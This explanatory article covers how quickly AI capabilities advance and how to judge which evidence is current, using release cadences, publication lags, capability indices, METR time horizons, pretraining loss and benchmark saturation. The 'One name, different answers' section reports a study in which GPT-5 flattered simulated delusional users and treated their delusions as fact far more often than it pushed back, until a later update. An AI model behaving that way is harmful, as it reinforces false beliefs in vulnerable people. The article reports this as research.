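# Keeping up with AI research: how fast the state of the art moves and how to tell what is current

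## What has to be followed and why it is hard

Keeping up with AI research means knowing, at a given date, what AI systems can do, how they behave, and how good the evidence for either is. This is hard because companies release new systems every few weeks or months, while the studies, safety tests and laws that deal with those systems take months or years. By the time a careful study of a chatbot reaches its readers, the company has usually released a newer version than the one the researchers tested.

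Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer.

### Models, products, papers and tests

People who say that "AI" has changed may mean a model, a product, the research literature or the tests. A model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers. A product such as ChatGPT wraps a model in instructions, filters, memory and web search, and the company can swap the model without renaming the product. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, and conversations begun with them continued automatically on newer models. A research paper stays as published, even if the system it describes has since changed.

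The tests change because models become too good for them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Once the top systems all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

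The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date, and the public frontier is the most capable ones that outsiders can use. The two differ because companies use some models internally before releasing them and never release others. "State of the art" more narrowly means the best result so far on one stated task, so a model can be state of the art in mathematics but behind other models in reading images.

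A score also depends on elicitation, which covers the settings, prompts, tools and reasoning time that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March 2023 version got 59.6% right when asked for a bare yes or no, and 84.0% when told to think step by step. A reader can't interpret either figure without knowing which prompt the testers used, and published studies often leave such details out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning was switched on.

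The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In November 2026, according to its developer *Changelog*, OpenAI began offering some of its existing models with a harness for clinical questions, which sends their web searches to a dedicated index of medical sources. A doctor testing that version and a programmer testing the ordinary one would both report on "GPT-6.2 Astra" but could reach different conclusions about its medical knowledge.

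Finally, a snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that developers could ask for "gpt-4-0314", the version of 14 March, instead of "gpt-4", which pointed to the latest version. Some names are meant to point to different models over time, and OpenAI changed the model behind "chat-latest" in August, October and November 2026.

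### One name, different answers

ChatGPT is an everyday example of how this affects evidence. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how OpenAI's models respond to someone sliding into conspiracy theories or delusions. A second AI model played the user for 20 turns from each of 14 opening messages. Graders then scored good responses, such as disagreeing or pointing to outside help, and bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as fact.

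An earlier benchmark had tested GPT-5 with the same openings in mid-August 2025, under the same model name and through the same kind of connection. Bad behaviour then outweighed good by about ten to one. In early October, the researchers found that good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor. The older GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the change, although 14 conversations is a small sample. OpenAI's update to help GPT-5 recognise distress better, announced on 3 October, may well be the cause. Anyone still citing the August result in November was warning about behaviour that had largely disappeared.

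The same study shows why model and product need separate names. Most researchers use a model through an application programming interface (API), a direct connection for software, because it is cheaper and easier to automate than typing into a chat window. When Kirgis and colleagues tried both, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT window that ordinary people use.

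Some changes are smaller than a new model and easier to miss. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two of its settings, and mistakenly reduced it at the "Extended" setting too. The company restored that setting on 4 February. For those 25 days, users who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it than before, even though the name hadn't changed.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is delivered, for example through new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider puts another model behind the name or withdraws the model. Facchini had language models play a venture investor, judging startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model was still available under its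 old identifier a year later. It still favoured graduates of elite universities, but the preference was only about four fifths as large as before.

A drop in a score does not always mean a loss of ability. When Chen and colleagues repeated their prime-number test on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June version had stopped writing out the steps that the prompt asked for, and it called nearly every number composite. Half the numbers on the list were composite, so calling them all composite would score about 50%. GPT-4 had changed how it responded to an instruction. That mattered a great deal to anyone relying on the instruction, but it is weak evidence that the model had become worse at mathematics.

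Requesting a specific snapshot of a model helps, but its behavior can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared the same snapshot in June and August and found that it had begun to refuse two questions it used to answer. A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but the provider still controls the software that serves the model, and customers have no setting that keeps that software fixed.

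There is also evidence that drift can be slight. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' ratings of past presidential actions for 25 days. The ratings from four model settings moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points, much of it ordinary randomness between runs. That was less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which the same settings differed from other models on a single day. But companies are not under pressure to fix political ratings. Where they are under pressure, as with chatbots' responses to delusional users, two months were enough to overturn a finding.

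### Five clocks

How quickly a finding becomes outdated depends on how long it takes to produce relative to the time between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its leading models came out 56 and 75 days apart.

Research papers lag behind model releases. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) measured how long 1,845 publications took to appear after the release of the newest model each one studied. The median was 218 days for preprints, which are papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them, and 504.5 days for journal articles.

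Clinical trials and laws take even longer. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, a phase 3 trial, the large test that normally precedes a drug's approval, lasts one to four years. Trials of AI tools can be shorter, but researchers still need to recruit patients and follow them up. As an example of a law, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared roughly halfway through the process, and the act entered into force in August 2024.

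| Clock | Typical duration | What the figure times |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | About two months | Gap between one company's leading models, second half of 2026 |
| Preprint | About 7 months | Release of the newest tested model to posting online |
| Journal article | About 17 months | Release of the newest tested model to online publication |
| Clinical trial | 1 to 4 years | Running time of a phase 3 drug trial |
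| Law | About 40 months | Proposal of the EU AI Act to its entry into force |

The rows measure different intervals, so exact ratios between them mean little. Gabashvili found a median of 137 days between one journal's receipt of an article and its publication. At that pace, a study of GPT-6 Astra submitted on the day of the model's release would be published in mid-January 2027, two months after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. That journal is not unusually slow. The Royal Society's *Publishing times* page lists medians for 2025 from 140 days at *Biology Letters* to 258 at *Proceedings A*.

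Most of the delay comes before peer review, so faster reviewing would shorten only the smaller part of it. In the articles whose dates Gabashvili could trace, the newest model was a median of 299 days old when the manuscript reached the journal. Researchers spend those months choosing a model, designing and running the study, writing it up and sometimes being turned down elsewhere.

Medical research has fallen behind new models over several years. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) examined 5,775 studies and found that by the second quarter of 2026, the newest model family in a study was on average about 18 months old. Medical researchers are moving to newer models, but at a little more than half the rate needed to stop the gap from growing.

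### From yearly conferences to continuous releases

For decades, a diligent reader could follow AI through a handful of yearly conferences. The papers described methods in enough detail for others to rebuild them, and many authors also published their code. During the 2010s, preprints made publication less dependent on the conference calendar, and then companies began to turn research systems into products. Today much of the news arrives as product announcements. OpenAI's changelog for developers has nine entries for November 2026 alone, covering new models, new prices and an "updated snapshot".

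Stanford's AI Index documents the shift with a database of notable models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI counted 87 from industry and one from academia. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code and made that code open source for four. As recently as 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as were released without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also did not disclose the parameter count (the usual measure of a model's size), the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest recent models.

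A second measure shows the same trend. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to the index's revised criteria and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But the added companies cannot explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, reported in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models.

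Because of this secrecy, someone has to test old findings again on a new model. With a full description of the model, an outsider could work out which findings probably still hold. Open-weight models are an important exception, because their developers publish the numbers learned in training for download. A downloaded copy does not change unless its owner changes it. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release among the notable models of 2025.

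### Who needs to keep up, and what they lose

Researchers can lose work when a model changes after its release. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened image understanding in two models it had released three days earlier, and advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again. Any image tests run on those models before the fix were affected by the bug. Keeping up also takes time. *AI Fatigue*, an opinion piece by a practitioner in Communications of the ACM, describes colleagues who spend more time absorbing new developments than advancing their own projects.

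Providers can change or withdraw an AI model after evaluators have tested it for safety or fairness. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the route that the audit used, and the fourth behaved differently. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of AI hiring tools and accepts the result as evidence for up to a year, but the providers in Facchini's study promised only zero to six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. An official can therefore hold a valid audit of a system that no longer exists, while the employer remains responsible for a change it did not make or see.

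Journalists risk reporting as current what was true of a model two generations ago. They may dismiss an ability that models have since gained, or raise alarm about a fault that the company has since fixed. Members of the public make the same mistake. Someone who tried a chatbot once, found it useless at tax questions and never went back is relying on a single test of a model that may since have been replaced.

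Newer evidence is not necessarily better. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a 500-day-old study can still be authoritative about what happened when people used a particular system, while a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if nobody knows which model or harness produced the score. Problems arise when people generalize a result beyond the system tested, for example by turning "this model failed in March" into "AI cannot do this".

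Keeping up therefore starts with measuring how fast the frontier moves and finding out what the strongest systems can do today. It then involves judging published studies, sifting new papers, estimating how much AI is speeding up its own development, and weighing what experts say. People need this knowledge to decide how to test a new model in the time available, how to write rules that outlast the models they were written for, and whether to slow development down.

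## Measuring how fast the frontier moves

Release dates show how often companies replace their models, but not how much each new model improves on the last. Researchers have tried to measure this in several ways. Some put many models' test scores on one scale, some express a model's ability as hours of human work, and some count how long each leading model stays in front. In November 2026 OpenAI made another measure possible by publishing how well its models predict text. All of these measures show fast improvement, but they give different answers about whether it is speeding up, partly because of how each one works.

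### One scale from many benchmarks

Because benchmarks saturate, no single one can compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which links benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. The method comes from the statistics of exams. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a critical essay on scales of this kind, explains the formula behind it:

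P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − B)))

C is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

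Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy test. Model Y scores 88% on that test and 27% on a harder one. Model Z was tested only on the harder one and scores 73%. With slopes of 1, Y is two units above X, the harder test is one unit above Y, and Z is one unit above the harder test. Z is therefore four units above X, even though they have no test in common. Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

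The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. Epoch AI first put GPT-5 at 2.7 and now puts it at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so it makes no sense to call a model at 150 "15% better" than one at 130. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which works out at about 18 points a year. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154, just over three months later in November 2025, a rate of about 14 points a year. A fair round figure for that period is 15 points a year.

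According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and the speedup began in April 2024. Small differences between models are less reliable than this trend. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate.

### Task length in hours of human work

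An ECI score has no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wanted a unit people already understand, so it proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR first times people with the relevant expertise as they do each task. One of the longer tasks, which involves speeding up a program for trade executions, takes human programmers about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR records which attempts succeed. For each model it fits a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time:

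P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))

This is the same curve as the ECI's, with the human time, t, in place of the benchmark's difficulty. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and b sets how steeply. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%.

A three-hour horizon means that the model fails about half of the tasks that take a person three hours. It does not mean that the model runs for three hours or that anyone can rely on it for three-hour jobs. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 had one of about three hours, roughly 5,400 times as long.

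If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its length after a time t is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time. METR's 2025 paper put D at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. When METR later revised its tasks and estimates, the newer models gave a much shorter figure, about 3.5 months or 105 days, as the forum post *METR Time Horizons* explains. METR updated its chart again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart and describes the exponential growth as continuing for some abilities.

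| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 hours |
| 105 days | 11 times | 124 hours |

Halving the doubling time makes the two-year forecast more than eleven times as large. Forecasters who agree about today's models can therefore disagree greatly about 2028's models because they fitted the trend to data from different years.

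### Where the tasks run out

The curve can't be fitted reliably unless the model fails some of the tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the collection, its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate of that point depends on a handful of results.

By early 2026 this had begun to happen. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Those estimates imply a doubling every two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon could have hardly increased or could have doubled almost four times.

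METR's estimate for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ranges for the two models overlap almost completely. A doubling time calculated from 12 and 16 hours would reflect the limits of the tasks more than the difference between the models.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Newsroom America reports that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the range in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by adding tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones. These tasks give stronger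 models more room to fail, but estimated human times are less certain than measured ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for failed human attempts, tasks that few people tried and tasks whose times METR had estimated. Counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

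This follows from the formula, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, h₀ is too short by that factor and D does not change. Only an error that grows with task length would change the trend, and there may be one. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

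### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a computer can check most of the results. Companies can train a model intensively on such tasks because the automatic check can also supply the reward. The time horizon therefore measures performance on the kind of work where AI has probably advanced fastest.

Even in software, work that passes automatic tests may not be good enough to use. METR's own *Notes* reports an experiment in which software project maintainers reviewed code by recent AI agents. They would have rejected about half of it, although all of it had passed the automatic tests of a well-known benchmark.

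METR also tried tasks that need more judgment. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results, relayed by Newsroom America, came from the same November update that showed continued exponential growth in other areas.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the charts with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%, the horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the way Naam converted ECI scores into METR's hours to get the projections. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than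 the extrapolations predicted, which a constant discount for messy work would not explain. A METR doubling time is therefore probably too optimistic for estimating how soon AI could take over a whole research project.

### How long a leader lasts

Counting how often the leading model changes avoids most of these difficulties, since it only requires knowing which model is ahead. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, according to an Epoch AI analysis described in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

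Each company's releases are further apart than that. OpenAI's recent leading models came out about two months or more apart, as did Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If three companies each release a leading model every ten weeks, on staggered dates, a new one arrives every three or four weeks. With a new leader every seven weeks, about half of these releases take first place.

The lead could change hands just as often if all three companies improved at half the speed, as long as they stayed close together. Frequent changes of leader are therefore better evidence of close competition than of large gains. The Decoder notes that the jumps between leaders have become more frequent but smaller. At 15 points a year, the frontier moves about two points in seven weeks. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro spans nearly seven points, so some of the 17 changes may have been noise in the scores.

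Turnover is a useful guide to how quickly statements go out of date. A sentence that names the best model has a good chance of being wrong within two months, but a description of what the best models can do will usually last longer, because the new leader tends to be only slightly better than the old one.

### How well models predict text

Large language models have two main training stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. It is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, and researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of two means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity,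 so lower is better for both.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published these figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. METR's analysis followed two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to mid-November, more than in the previous three years.

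The factor of seven is less certain than the change of direction. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the sample of code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were. The chart would then omit some real progress made before 2026 and make the later fall look more exceptional than it was.

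A ratio of two speeds is also large when the slower one is close to zero, and OpenAI's earlier pretraining had barely improved. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although almost three years separate them. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. In that case, loss would fall steeply now and more slowly later. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different texts,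 so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

The loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR saw no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem, and that progress in this skill could have driven benchmark results in the years when the loss hardly moved. For now, the sevenfold figure describes OpenAI's pretraining after a long lull, not the speed of AI progress in general.

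### Scales without equal units

Lewis's objection applies to every scale in use. To say that progress is accelerating, one has to compare the sizes of two improvements on a scale where each unit always means the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, but a mathematics exam doesn't, because going from four right answers to six may take much more or much less learning than going from six to eight. The exam can still show who is probably better. Lewis argues that measures of AI are similar: they can reliably rank systems, but not show how far apart they are.

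How large an advance looks depends on the chart's vertical axis. The time horizon rose from 5 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On a linear chart, that 7-hour gain is larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic chart, it is a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The data do not settle which chart shows "capability". Lewis considers the steep curve of the time horizon and the nearly straight line of the ECI to be essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

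The ECI's units come from Epoch AI's assumption that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, but other shapes can fit the scores equally well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since even replacing the scores with ranks leaves the broad picture much the same. The greater worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their own day. If new tests cover narrower or wider ranges of ability than old ones, a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. This distortion may affect both the ECI and the time horizon, so the speed-up both show in 2024 may not be independent evidence of faster progress.

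*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) provides direct evidence that the time horizon's units are uneven. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Elsewhere, difficulty rose about as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

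This unevenness would make progress look too fast while the best models were crossing the easy stretch, and slower afterward. GPT-5 was well past that stretch by August 2025, but the doubling time for 2025 models was still about 3.5 months. So the easy stretch cannot explain the rapid growth in 2025.

A narrower claim also avoids Lewis's objection. "The software tasks that AI completes half the time are doubling in length every few months" is about tasks and hours, and hours have equal units. The objection applies when someone reads this as "AI is becoming twice as capable every few months".

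### Which accelerations hold up

The acceleration with the strongest evidence came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for it with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the results of later models. On the first three measures, the best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The overall result held when Epoch AI repeated the analysis in ways that stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

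WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so the evidence of acceleration is solid only for that kind of work.

Dividing the ECI record by company helps to answer Lewis's suspicion of a shared distortion. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did this in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) and found that the 2024 speed-up occurred in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept their old pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two. Both companies should have sped up at about the same score if the cause was an uneven stretch of the scale, or at about the same date if it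 was a shift in the benchmarks. They sped up about a year apart, which suggests that something changed inside each company, although the data are sparse.

OpenAI sped up first and set the pace, and Anthropic later sped up too and overtook it. The two accelerations therefore do not multiply to make the frontier twice as fast in 2024 and twice as fast again in 2025.

METR examined the more recent change with access to Anthropic's internal information. Progress on Anthropic's version of the capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's broader estimate is about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. The change would be modest at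 the lower end, but at the upper end one year would bring as much progress as three years did at the earlier rate.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Using the chart that remains, dprkay (2026) shows in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fit well with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The choice of tests may matter too. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long computer tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent movement in Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster since late 2025, at least on programming,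 but the evidence does not yet show whether this is a lasting change of speed or one large step followed by a smaller acceleration.

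## Finding out what the strongest systems can do today

Trend lines show the pace of progress, but most people have a narrower question, such as whether AI can translate a contract or build a phone app today. A trend can't answer that, because models improve unevenly. Five steps help to get a current answer:

1. Identify the best models that outsiders can use, and note the date.
2. Find a test of the ability on which those models still get clearly different scores.
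3. Check the settings, tools and harness behind the scores.
4. Look for evidence from real work.
5. Allow for models and versions that outsiders can't test.

### Naming the public frontier

The ECI is a convenient place to start. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 23 October 2026. In the 11 November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Six days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2. So in early December the public frontier consisted of at least two models, neither of which had been available to outsiders a month earlier.

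The best model also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI overall when Lee split the index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Even an old model's score needs a date, because it can change. Lee reports an overall score of 164 for Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart report 166. Epoch AI estimates every model's score from all the results together, so new results for other models probably caused the difference.

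### Tests that no longer separate models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation by how close together the best models' scores are, using an index that runs from 0 to 1:

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the statistical uncertainty in the difference between those scores. If the difference is small compared with SE, R is near 0 and S is near 1.

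If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 10 points, so R is 0.2 and S is 0.96. If the fifth-best model scored 78% instead, S would drop to 0.33.

Ten points is a lot of uncertainty for 400 questions. It is that high because the researchers use the square root of the number of questions, so 400 counts as 20, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. If they counted all 400 questions, S in the first case would be 0.44.

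Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 widely used language benchmarks and found that 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation. That share, nearly half, is a rough figure. When they repeated the calculation with the full number of questions, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The index also can't be used to distinguish a test on which the best models all score near the maximum from one on which they all score about 30%, because it only measures how close their scores are to each other.

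A new test may already be saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Larger tests were less prone to saturation, but partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions.

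Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions from many disciplines, shows how quickly a hard test can become manageable. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. The tools account for part of the rise, but anyone who still thinks AI fails the exam is badly out of date. A score of 74% doesn't by itself mean the exam is saturated, because the best models may still score clearly differently on it.

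Some other tests no longer separate the strongest models well. According to the newsletter Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), using data up to March 2026, found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on a popular coding benchmark but 9.1 points apart on a science test, so one kind of test can stop separating models while another still does.

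GDPx is a test on which the best models still have plenty of room to improve. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced it on 2 November in the newsletter SemiAnalysis. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the top score they reported was 12%. They designed the test to challenge the best models, so this score doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the work in those fields. The test is useful for comparing models. By 26 November, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rated it poor at software engineering.

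Low scores can also come from a faulty test. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, judged three flawed and could not find enough information to judge the other four. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the automatic checks rejected correct solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed.

Writing harder questions is slow and expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a question separates models only if its difficulty is close to their ability, because all the models get easier questions right and harder ones wrong. As models improve, fewer people can write useful questions and check the answers, so each new question costs more. The paper's data on experts' pay come from micro1, a company in that labour market, so the amounts deserve some caution, but the basic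 argument doesn't depend on them.

### Learning from how a model solves a task

A saturated test may still be useful if someone looks at the solutions as well as the score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly and gave them to models from the next half-year. The researchers kept only the correct answers, so scores could not be used to rank the models. A language model then compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of how two models reached their answers, to judge which model was more capable. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions.

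The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a simple baseline that gives every new model the average ability of the older ones. That baseline is easy to beat because it allows for no progress. The improvement over it was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

When the researchers tested the method as if it were early 2025, it badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, because it had learned to estimate ability from models that worked differently. The method also does better with a model's written reasoning, which companies often withhold. Without it, errors were three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. So the method can help estimate the ability of an ordinary successor to a known model, but it may miss the kind of change people most want to know about.

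### What produced the score

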